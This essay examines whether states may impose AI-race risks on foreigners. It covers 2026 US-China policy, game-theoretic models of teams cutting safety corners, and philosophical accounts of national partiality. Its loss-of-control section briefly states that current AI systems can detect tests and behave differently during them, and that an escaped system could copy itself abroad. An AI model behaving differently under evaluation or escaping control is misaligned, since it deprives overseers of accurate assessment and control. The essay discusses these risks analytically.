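# Favoring Compatriots and Imposing Risk on Foreigners in the AI Race

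## What an AI race is, and the moral question it raises for foreigners

An AI race is a competition in which states, usually working through private companies, try to build advanced artificial intelligence before their rivals do. People who want their state to race mostly argue that winning would benefit its citizens, above all by protecting them from a hostile power. But much of the harm a race could cause would fall on people in other countries, who have no vote in the matter. Whether a state may risk foreigners' lives for the sake of its own people is a question in political philosophy that predates AI.

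Two hypothetical cases show why the answer is not obvious. In the first, a government buys 10,000 courses of a drug during an epidemic and gives them all to its own citizens. A poorer neighboring country cannot afford the drug, and 100 people die there who could have been saved with some of those courses. In the second, a government builds a chemical plant on its border, where the wind blows toward a neighboring country. The plant gives its citizens jobs and cheap fertilizer, but it has a 1% chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people across the border. The expected number of foreign deaths is 100 in both cases, but most people would excuse the first government, perhaps with some unease, and would say that the second needs its neighbors' agreement or a much better reason for building the plant.

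A national AI race resembles both cases. A state that spends its own money, chips and engineers on AI, and lets its own hospitals and firms use the results first, is like the government with the drug. The race is also like the plant, because an accident with a very capable AI system, or a war over who controls one, would harm people in other countries. The comparison with the plant is imperfect, though. Engineers can study earlier accidents at similar plants, but nobody has a record of what happens when AI becomes more capable than its makers. If AI goes wrong badly enough, it also endangers the racing state's own citizens. And a state may race because it believes another state is already building a more dangerous system.

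### What counts as racing

The goal of the race is usually artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the term for AI systems that can pursue complex goals on their own over long periods and do every kind of cognitive work at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far beyond that level. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that many people now expect AGI within a decade and a few think it is already here.

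Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a state as racing when the aim of reaching AGI before others mainly drives its choices about frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. It avoids anything that would slow its own developers, whether legal rules or voluntary restraint, and tries to slow everyone else's. It also gives up some safety for speed, which is the part that matters most for foreigners. A country is not racing if it builds quickly because it has good engineers and would stop for a safety problem even if a rival then overtook it.

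This trade looks worthwhile because the winner is supposed to gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all other states. The argument is that AGI would do most of the work that people do, large numbers of such systems would speed up research and growth, and a state far ahead in both would soon be far ahead militarily. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that without this prize there would be no race in the proper sense. Competition over national income, for example, has no end point, and a country that falls behind can catch up later, which it could not do against a rival with a decisive strategic advantage. They also doubt that the winner would gain this advantage, since a rival close behind could steal the leading model or sabotage the data center that runs it.

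A state can defend racing as good for itself or as morally right, and the two defenses need different support. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concentrate on self-interest, which they present as a two-player game in which only the order of the payoffs matters. If neither player races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had held back. They then correct two of the payoffs, lowering mutual racing to 1 because of the catastrophic risks and racing alone to 3 because the winner may not achieve dominance. A state then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, though it still does better to race against one that races.

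Neither version of the game includes payoffs for anyone but the players, so both leave out bystander nations, which neither race nor threaten a racing state but bear part of the risk. This is not a flaw in a paper about self-interest. But a government could work through the analysis, disagree with the numbers, and conclude that racing does serve its citizens, and it still wouldn't know whether racing is morally permissible.

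The moral defense does take outsiders into account. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that on a cosmopolitan view, which gives everyone's interests equal weight wherever they live, this defense works only if one state's victory would be much better for the world. Someone might hold, for instance, that a liberal democracy would be much less likely than an authoritarian state to abuse a decisive strategic advantage. They believe their objections defeat this defense too. Even if they are wrong, comparing outcomes may not settle the matter. Fertilizer from the border plant might save more people around the world than an accident would kill, but the people downwind could still complain that nobody had asked them.

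### American and Chinese positions in late 2026

The banner on the American government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* reads, "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Donald Trump signed an executive order on September 29, 2026 that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the official phrase covers AI in general, including systems well short of what researchers call superintelligence.

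On September 12 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. A day later Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins". He also expected winning to help with the risks, according to Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that he would not let anyone stifle it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

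It is less clear how far this amounts to racing in the strict sense. The refusal to slow American developers fits the definition, but the effort to slow China is patchier. In November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad, yet the government still licenses sales of Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Rendall and colleagues read the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently raced. The government also describes a more modest prize than world domination. Its website states that whoever builds the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits.

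Whether China is racing is disputed. Rendall and colleagues think it is not obviously doing so, at least in public. They see less secrecy and looser technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that people and firms tied to the United States have created almost all of the narrative that China is racing toward superintelligence. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, also doubt that China is racing, and compare the American alarm over a Chinese startup's language model in January 2025 to the alarm over the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957.

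Xi Jinping's public statements partly support those who doubt that China is racing. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, the Chinese state news agency's account of the leaders' November 19 meeting, Xiong (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. But a state that was racing would also have good reason to say this, and Rendall and colleagues themselves cite a news report that China has begun to talk about superintelligence. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, casts the American lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use.

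The two governments do negotiate. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to Bessent in AsiaOne, Trump and Xi agreed in November that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Bessent added that this had nothing to do with the competition. The agreement may lower the danger of an accidental war, but it doesn't limit how fast either country can develop AI.

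### The complaint from countries outside the race

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its models Mythos and Fable. Less than two weeks earlier the company had announced that it would extend Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government later lifted the order. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the episode as a reminder of how much of the world depends on American decisions. According to the paper, foreign governments fear missing the benefits of advanced AI while still bearing the brunt of its harms.

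The examples of the drug and the plant show how those two fears differ. A hospital in Lisbon that loses access to Mythos loses a benefit that someone else built, so its grievance is like that of the country without the drug. If an American or Chinese system helps an attacker shut that hospital down, the hospital's grievance is much closer to that of the people downwind of the plant. Diplomats have reason to voice both fears at once, but a moral argument needs to treat them separately, because a state may be entitled to keep its best models at home and still have no right to endanger the people it shuts out.

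Aditya Vashistha, who studies computing at Cornell University, also complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) that the rest of the world has little say in how the United States and China build, test and govern AI. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) relays the essay's figures. Between 2022 and June 2026, the United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity, China 10%, and all other countries together 18%. The Carnegie Endowment also found that three-quarters of the 10,000 or more authors it studied from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, worked for American or Chinese employers. These figures show who builds the technology, but they don't measure who would suffer if it failed, since a country without a single data center can still bear a full share of the danger.

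Outsiders have some choice over whose AI they use. Dhanani (2026) argues in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that countries of the Global South are gaining choices as China, India and the Gulf states offer more AI technology. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues similarly that middle powers can keep some independence by working together, though none can match the two leaders alone. However, experts in AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) warn that countries may not be able to choose freely between the two for much longer. But being able to choose a supplier does not give a government a veto over how safely either power builds its AI.

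### An argument against racing for compatriots' sake

Philosophers have a pair of terms for the contrast between the drug and the plant. A positive duty is a duty to aid or benefit someone, and a negative duty is a duty not to harm someone. National partiality means giving the interests of compatriots, one's fellow citizens, more weight than the equal interests of foreigners. Most people accept it where positive duties are concerned, though philosophers disagree about its grounds, and most people also think that negative duties hold across borders. Together these beliefs yield an argument:

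1. A state may favor compatriots when it confers benefits.
2. A state may not impose serious harm on foreigners in order to benefit compatriots.
3. A state that races imposes a serious risk of harm on foreigners.
4. So partiality toward compatriots does not justify racing.

The conclusion removes only one justification for racing and leaves others in place, such as self-defense or the consent of the people at risk.

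A strict cosmopolitan will reject premise 1 and say that a state should not favor its own citizens even with medicine. This objection doesn't help the racing state, because if partiality justifies nothing, it does not justify racing. The premise is a concession to the other side, made so that nobody can dismiss the argument as a demand that governments treat the whole world as their electorate.

Premise 2 is more open to objection. A committed nationalist may reply that partiality also weakens negative duties, so that a state may accept more harm to foreigners than to its own people. Others will accept the rule but deny that it is absolute. An exception might be justified if the alternative were permanent domination by a tyranny with a decisive strategic advantage. Premise 2 must also be worded to cover side effects. The deaths from poisoning in the fertilizer plant example would be a side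 effect of production, not a means to it, so a premise that excluded side effects would permit both the plant and the race.

The factual dispute is over premise 3. Only the added risk counts against a racing state, meaning the chance of a harm if it races minus the chance if it does not. The added risk could be small if a rival will race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that most of the dangers are present even when only one's adversary races, but they answer that no rival is certain to race and that restraint makes a rival less likely to. The added risk could even be negative if racing makes the harm less likely. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead can give up part of it to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues find this plan unclear and see little sign that the current American government would use a lead that way.

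Premise 3 also raises questions that no forecast could answer. If a terrorist misuses a model that a racing state built, it is debatable how much of the harm the state imposed and how much it only failed to prevent. If a country ends up poorer and weaker because another country won the race, whether that loss counts as a harm depends on what its people were entitled to.

There is also a gap between premises 2 and 3, because one forbids harm and the other concerns only a risk of harm. A rule against every risk to foreigners would ban all flights that cross a border, so the argument needs some account of which risks count as serious. The size of the risk to each person is not enough to decide this. Many people would accept a one-in-100,000 chance of death for a pleasant weekend, but if eight billion people each faced that risk, the expected number of deaths would be 80,000.

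## How racing could raise the risk to people in other countries

A race could harm people abroad by putting dangerous AI in the hands of attackers, by starting a war, or by leading developers to lose control of a system they had rushed to build, and each of these would put different people at risk.

### Misuse

A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. If the developer first shares the model only with software makers, those companies can fix many flaws before attackers have a model as capable. A developer in a race has reason to shorten this period of limited access, and to spend less on safeguards and on protecting the model from theft.

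Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) point out in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that criminals have already stolen and used cyberweapons that the US government built. A thief who has a cyberweapon's code can use it without the materials and factory needed to build a missile from a stolen design. Rendall and colleagues report a related worry that AI might favor attackers over defenders in biology by helping states or smaller groups invent new weapons. An engineered disease would spread beyond the country where someone released it. It would probably do the most damage in places where hospitals are weak and vaccines arrive late, and few of those places have any part in the race.

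Racing can also slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, because a government that sees a model as a strategic asset may guard it closely. The US government did this when it briefly cut off foreigners' access to Mythos. Attackers then wait longer for such a model, but so do the foreign engineers who would have used it for defense.

The winning government could also misuse the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this among catastrophic risks, which they define as events at least as bad as the deaths of 100 million people. Foreigners would have the most to fear from a government that used AI to dominate the world, since they could not vote it out, though its own citizens might not be able to either. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that whoever controlled such a system would hold so much power at home that democratic checks would probably fail.

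### War

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they arm in response and everyone ends up in more danger. This can happen even if no state wants to attack another. Bad information makes it worse, as it did in the missile race of the 1950s. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, hoping the United States would give way. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

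AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile arsenals. Rendall and colleagues note that measurements of AI are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may judge the balance of power differently and both expect to win a war.

A race could also lead to an attack before anyone has built superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence could give a country the decisive advantage that motivates the race only if it overcame a rival's nuclear deterrent, meaning the rival's ability to strike back if attacked. A nuclear-armed rival that expected this would see the project as a threat to its existence and would have to act early. It might attack data centers and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional bombs and hope the war stayed small.

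Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a government would take this gamble. They expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They add that an attack might not stop the program, and that both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But they think an attack would become more likely if a rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

Even if nobody plans a war, faster automation leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. A nuclear state that is losing ground might let AI decide when to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. The November agreement between Trump and Xi on human involvement doesn't bind other nuclear states. AI could also help inspectors monitor arms agreements and help leaders avoid misjudgments, as Rendall and colleagues acknowledge, but a state could get these benefits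 without racing.

The people of Taiwan are probably the foreigners most at risk, because the island makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips and its status is already in dispute. Its neighbors come next, especially those that host American forces. Fallout and failed harvests from a large nuclear war would also kill people in neutral countries.

### Loss of control

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding the behavior they want. This shapes how a system behaves in training, but Rendall and colleagues stress that developers mostly don't know why it behaves that way, since many different goals can produce the same behavior. Current systems can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them, so a good test score is weak evidence of how a system will behave in use. Developers can lower the danger by studying a system for longer and releasing it in stages, but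 in a race, each month of delay gives rivals time to catch up.

If a very capable system escaped control, it could copy itself to computers in any country. A racing state therefore puts its own citizens at risk too, which gives it a selfish reason for caution that the government with the border plant did not have.

A country may take a risk that threatens foreigners even if it threatens its own people too. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the American atomic bomb, feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. His colleagues' calculations made this look very unlikely, but some of them still worried until the first test in 1945. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Americans went ahead partly because they were unsure how much progress Germany had made. If the test had ignited the atmosphere, it would have killed people in every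 country, almost none of whom knew about it.

### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a simple model to show how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still choose to risk one. Each of n teams has a capability, set at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds the AI. That team's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

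A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

In a race with µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose their safety levels without knowing how capable anyone is. If both choose 0.8, a team that lowers its level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. It also adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster in the half of cases where it wins, so it loses 0.005. Each team therefore gains overall by lowering its safety level. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal, and the chance of disaster is then 50%. In general, the safety level for n teams is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

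The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues also cover teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

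In these cases, more teams and more enmity raise the risk. Knowledge also raises it, because a team takes the largest risks when it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close. A higher µ lowers the risk because skill then matters more relative to skimping on safety.

A bystander nation that didn't care who won would want every team to choose complete safety. The teams choose less because they weigh a disaster against their own chance of winning, and the bystander has no such chance. The percentages mean little because Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team can remove all risk by choosing complete safety, and nobody knows how to make advanced AI completely safe. Under that assumption, a single team without rivals would cause no disasters, so competition accounts for all the danger.

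### What later models add

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, and find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely. They also revise the lesson about information, finding that openness is riskier than each state knowing only its own capability only if the race is highly decisive. States that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and feel less pressure to race, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. A bystander nation would therefore usually make itself safer by calling for openness, but perhaps not if the prize is a decisive strategic advantage and two rivals are evenly matched.

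In Stafford and colleagues' analysis, a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided it is not very capable or is only moderately hostile to the leader. A capable and very hostile state may use it while still behind. This matters for the argument that a comfortable lead makes everyone safer, because the rival may see that lead as a reason to take the risk.

In other models, fear of disaster can stop a race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At risk levels in between, either outcome is stable. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. The firms care about a disaster only because it would end their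 profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted any of society's other losses.

The 2025 paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is more pessimistic. It argues that a catastrophe that hits every competitor does not affect their decisions about whether to move first, so making the catastrophe worse does not slow the race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a different result because a state in their model can change the risk by pausing. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner has raced and zero if it has paused. Whether states race then depends on how bad each thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely.

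Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues then imply that both states race if a catastrophe would cost less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. If it would cost more than about 8.9 times that value, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between those figures, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause. Katzke and Futerman think the real contest is like this middle case, where the outcome depends on trust. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that cumulative risks such as misuse could create conditions for cooperation.

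These figures include only the harm a catastrophe would do to the state itself. A government that also counted foreign deaths would use a higher figure, and might conclude that it should pause where a purely self-interested government would race.

### Added risk

Forecasts of AI catastrophe usually give the total risk, but a state that races is responsible for the risk it adds. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a state races and 19% if it does not. Foreigners have reason to fear the whole 20%, but racing adds one percentage point. If the figures were 2% and 0%, foreigners would be much safer overall, but the state would be responsible for twice as much added risk.

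The total risk can be misleading because it doesn't show how much racing adds. Rodriguez and Cox report that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to restrain AI development together and verify that both comply. That risk would remain even if the two countries agreed not to race. Roussel and colleagues also use 15%, but as the risk when the winner has raced, and in their model racing adds all of it.

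The added risk also depends on whether one state stops racing or all of them do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three competing AI companies with the same companies under a common rule. In its main scenario, which is not a forecast, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the companies race and 6% under the rule. The race adds 69 percentage points of risk, but no company could remove that much by slowing down alone.

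In the two-team example, if one team switches to complete safety and the other stays at 0.5, the less careful team wins far more often, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%. If the other team instead sees the switch and chooses its best response, it raises its own safety level to about 0.82, because it no longer has to cut as many corners to win, and the chance of disaster falls to about 12%. The first team's racing therefore adds about 6 percentage points to the chance of disaster in the first case and 38 in the second, depending only on how its rival reacts. Whether a state may subtract the harm that a rival would have done anyway is partly a moral question, but these figures show that the answer could matter a great deal.

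### The case that racing makes foreigners safer

If a careful state slows down and a careless one overtakes it, the careful state's restraint may increase the danger to everyone. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds this in a model of two countries that assumes the rival learns half as much from its safety research as the leader does. Some rules that slow the leader make it less likely to cause a catastrophe but raise the risk for the world, because they delay the leader late in development and let the rival catch up when both have highly capable systems. Any state that expects to be the more careful one can use this argument, and probably both would. The argument supports going fast enough to stay ahead, but a leader that drops its own precautions to do so gives up the greater care that made its lead valuable.

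Another argument is that safety research depends on progress in AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, give two reasons: researchers may need to study very capable systems, since findings from weaker ones may not carry over, and capable systems could do some of the research. If that is right, slowing AI development would also slow safety research, and people abroad would gain less from the delay.

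How much they would gain from delay depends on how much a month of safety work achieves. In Gan's model of competing companies, the slow path looks much safer because safety knowledge grows steadily with time. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong everyone's exposure to dangerous systems, and even the common rule would not slow development. Nobody has measured the effect of safety work well enough to settle the dispute. But the argument that researchers need frontier systems supports continued progress more than racing, because a state could accept it and still stop to study each system before building the next.

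Racing probably adds risk when the leading states are close together in the race and each would show restraint if the other did. The argument that racing lowers risk depends on the leader being more careful than its rivals and staying careful under pressure.

### An illustration: 1 in 1,000

None of these models gives a reliable figure for the added risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a state's decision to race adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. This is the difference that racing makes after accounting for how rivals would react, and the total risk could be much higher.

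With 8.3 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8.3 million. If the United States is the racing state, about 8 million of these would be outside its borders; if China is, about 6.9 million would be. The 8.3 million is a probability-weighted average, and the actual number of deaths from this catastrophe would be either zero or 8.3 billion.

Each foreigner bears the same added risk as each citizen of the racing state, 1 in 1,000. But the citizens may gain a great deal if their state wins, and in a democracy they can vote against the government that took the risk.

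## Why favoring compatriots in aid differs from harming foreigners for them

A state that exposes foreigners and citizens to the same added risk may still be treating foreigners unfairly, even if it thinks itself generous because most people would let it treat its own citizens better. The law in several areas requires a state to take more care with foreigners than with its own people.

### Burdens that stop at the border

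Goodin (1988), in *What is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, gives examples of burdens that international and domestic law generally let a state impose on its own citizens but not on foreigners. He treats the law as a rough guide to settled moral belief. A government may conscript its own citizens, even those who live abroad, but not foreigners who live on its territory. Britain may requisition a British ship in Dutch waters, but it may not take a Dutch ship in British waters except in an extreme emergency. A state may harm its own people by damming a river that lies wholly inside its borders, or by letting factory fumes damage their health and property, but it may not do either to people across a border. When Goodin wrote, American law capped the liability of nuclear plant operators at $560 million. If a meltdown near Detroit had spread pollution into Canada, he argues, international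 law would not have let the United States apply that cap to Canadian victims.

These rules are not conclusive evidence about morality, because governments make international law with one another, and a rule against cross-border fumes may protect the neighboring government's authority as much as its people's health. Goodin also grants that states owe their citizens more in many other ways. A state must protect its citizens from attack, even when they are abroad, and provide them with basic necessities, but without a treaty it has no legal duty to do either for foreigners abroad. Citizenship therefore seems to strengthen positive duties and weaken some negative ones.

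The common idea that a special tie magnifies existing duties can explain why letting a compatriot starve is worse than letting a foreigner starve, though both are wrong. It can't explain why the law treats poisoning a foreigner's air as worse than poisoning a compatriot's, because a magnifier should strengthen negative duties too. The idea that special ties multiply duties by creating new ones, as a lease creates a duty to let a tenant live in a room, can't explain this either. Multiplication should give a state more duties not to harm its citizens, but citizenship seems to cancel some.

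Goodin finds that both ideas fit the facts only if a state is a kind of mutual-benefit society. Its members may impose burdens on one another because those burdens produce benefits that they share. A citizen who loses a field to a reservoir may get cheap electricity from it, or use a road built across someone else's field. Outsiders have no claim on the benefits, so members are not allowed to impose the burdens on them.

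This explains why a foreigner might object to a risk that a citizen accepts. Citizens of the racing state bear the added risk as members of a society that stands to gain if it wins, while a farmer in Peru bears the same risk from somebody else's project. To follow the rules of a mutual-benefit society, the state would have to confine the risk within its borders, which is impossible with a catastrophe that kills everyone.

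Goodin nevertheless rejects this model because it is wrong about who belongs. If membership depended on contribution, foreign workers who have spent decades supporting a country's economy would be full members, but many states deny them this. People with severe disabilities who will always receive more than they contribute would have no claim, yet states support them and most people are glad of it.

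Goodin suggests instead that everyone has the same general duties to everyone else, and that people fulfill many of these duties better by dividing the work. If hundreds of people on a beach all try to rescue one swimmer, they get in each other's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. Hospitals assign each patient a doctor for similar reasons. In his view, borders similarly assign people to governments, and a government puts its own citizens first because other governments are responsible for everyone else. This explains why favoring its citizens doesn't permit a state to harm foreigners. A doctor may spend her day on her own patients, but she may not injure another doctor's patients to help her own.

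Goodin's account also allows a state to favor its own citizens only if it can presume that everyone else has a capable protector too. An AI race may violate this condition. People whose protector fails them become the responsibility of all states together, much as a hospital is responsible for a patient it forgot to assign to a doctor. Goodin had refugees and poor countries in mind, but the reasoning extends to AI. The government of Ghana can't inspect or shut down an American or Chinese data center, so it can do little to protect Ghanaians from what happens there. If Goodin is right, the racing states have some responsibility for Ghanaians' safety.

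### Whether a state may favor compatriots even in aid

Goodin's conclusion is close to cosmopolitanism. He thinks that borders assign people to governments badly, leaving some states with many needy people and few resources, and that giving compatriots priority is therefore often wrong. William Godwin went further in 1793. In Goodin's retelling, a fire traps a famous public benefactor and your own mother, and you have time to save only one. Godwin would save the benefactor, and he asked what magic there was in the word "my". A strict cosmopolitan asks the same about "my country" and would send each dose of medicine wherever it did the most good.

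Strict cosmopolitans can still disagree about racing. Godwin was an early utilitarian. Utilitarians add up the good and bad results for everyone, so they might let a state endanger foreigners if the expected benefits to the world were large enough. A cosmopolitan who thinks harming people is worse than failing to help them would probably refuse.

Most people reject Godwin's answer, but they may find it hard to say what justifies partiality between compatriots, most of whom never meet. In *The Limits of National Partiality* (1997), McMahan considers several justifications. He writes about nations, whose members are usually citizens of the same state. He doubts that a shared national character is enough, because many compatriots lack the traits that nationalists admire and many foreigners have them. Shared values could at most permit partiality, not require it. Two philosophers who love rational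 argument may favor each other, but they have no duty to do so, since one could escape such a duty by converting to mysticism.

McMahan finds better grounds in reciprocity and gratitude. Compatriots benefit from one another's work and cooperation and owe a fair return. They also owe gratitude to the nation, which gave them a language, institutions and much of their culture, and they often show it by helping its members. According to Davis (2021), in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, Thomas Hurka instead grounds partiality in a history of doing good or suffering evil together. Brighouse and Swift ask which kinds of partiality people must show to enjoy the goods of a particular relationship.

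These grounds support helping compatriots much better than they support harming foreigners. A woman who owes her neighbor money should repay it from her own savings, and the debt does not entitle her to gamble with a stranger's savings. Citizens can share a health service, a parliament and a history without endangering anyone abroad. But this argument assumes that duties to compatriots cannot outweigh the duty not to harm strangers, and some philosophers reject that assumption.

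### Giving benefits, preventing harm and causing it

Even parents, who have the strongest claim to be partial, may not do just anything for their children. McMahan thinks that partiality justifies the most when people distribute benefits, somewhat less when they prevent harm, and much less when they cause it. A parent may buy her child an expensive present even though the money would do more good if spent on toys for poorer children. She may also save her own child from death rather than two strangers' children if she can't save them all. But she may not kill an innocent child for organs, even if her own two children will die without transplants. McMahan expects the limits to be tighter for compatriots because the bond between them is weaker.

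The transplant case is an imperfect guide to racing because the parent needs the child's death to get the organs, whereas deaths abroad would be a side effect of a race. Many people who condemn the transplant would allow some deaths as side effects of a good enough project.

Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, draws a line that covers side effects as well. He divides the duty to respect human rights into four duties and gives each a different weight against duties at home. Applied to AI, they might look like this:

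| Duty toward foreigners | How far a state may favor compatriots | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not to violate their basic rights | Not at all | Not releasing a system that is likely to kill people abroad |
| To provide resources they need | It may give compatriots' interests more weight | Sharing a model that diagnoses disease |
| To protect them from violations by others | It may give compatriots' interests more weight | Helping foreign hospitals block attackers who use AI |
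| To step in when others have failed in their responsibility | Social justice at home generally comes first | Paying for defenses that another government neglected |

Miller applies the duty not to violate rights strictly, even in a version of the trolley problem. Someone at a switch can divert a runaway trolley away from a compatriot and onto another track, where it will hit a foreigner. Davis reports that Miller thinks diverting it would be wrong. In Miller's view, shared nationality does not justify doing so, even though the foreigner's death would be a side effect, as a death from an AI race would be.

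The positive duties are less definite. *What do we owe others as a matter of global justice* (2008), a critique of Miller, argues that he leaves unclear how strong these duties are toward foreigners compared with compatriots. This matters for AI because a state whose model helped a terrorist attack a foreign city may say that it only failed to protect the city, and that failure would be judged by a standard that allows some partiality toward compatriots.

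### Killing to protect one's own

Miller's rule is hard to reconcile with war. Almost every war kills innocent people, so if nothing could outweigh their right to life, no country could justifiably defend itself. Lazar, in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* (2013), argues that part of what justifies killing in war is the duty to protect one's family, friends and comrades. He calls such duties associative because they come from valuable relationships. Most philosophers think associative duties can't outweigh serious negative duties to strangers, but Lazar thinks they sometimes can.

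Lazar begins with a meteor that will kill five people unless a woman deflects it with a missile, in which case it will kill one bystander. He thinks she should deflect it. He then imagines two meteors, one heading for five strangers and the other for the woman's daughter. She has only one missile, and the meteor she deflects will land harmlessly. Lazar thinks she should save her daughter. If saving her daughter matters more than saving the five, and saving the five matters more than not killing the bystander, then saving her daughter matters more than not killing the bystander. So if a single meteor threatens her daughter, she should deflect it even if it then kills a stranger.

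Lazar illustrates this with invented weights, of which only the order matters. The reasons against killing the bystander add up to 1,000, the reasons to save the five to 1,050, and the reasons to save the daughter to 1,100. The last figure is open to doubt. Perhaps the woman is permitted to save her daughter instead of the five only because morality can't demand such a terrible sacrifice. That would excuse her from saving the five, but it wouldn't show that she may kill anyone. Lazar himself notes that a person may save her own life rather than the lives of ten strangers, but may not kill two people to save herself. His argument is therefore strongest if the woman has a duty to save her daughter, not just a permission, and he admits that he has no conclusive argument for such a duty.

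Lazar extends his argument from families to armies by imagining a village of 100 families. Raiders on horseback attack it with innocent people tied to their horses as shields. Lazar argues that if each villager may defend his own family even though this endangers the shields, the villagers may also appoint a militia to defend all the families. The militia then carries out duties that villagers owe to the people they love. A state's army does the same, so Lazar doesn't have to show that compatriots owe each other anything as compatriots.

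A government could use this argument to defend racing, saying that its citizens must protect their children from a hostile power with superior AI and that it is racing on the citizens' behalf. Lazar forbids killing that uses the victims, such as killing them for their organs, but a race would not use anyone in this way. In this respect, his view leaves more room for racing than Miller's does.

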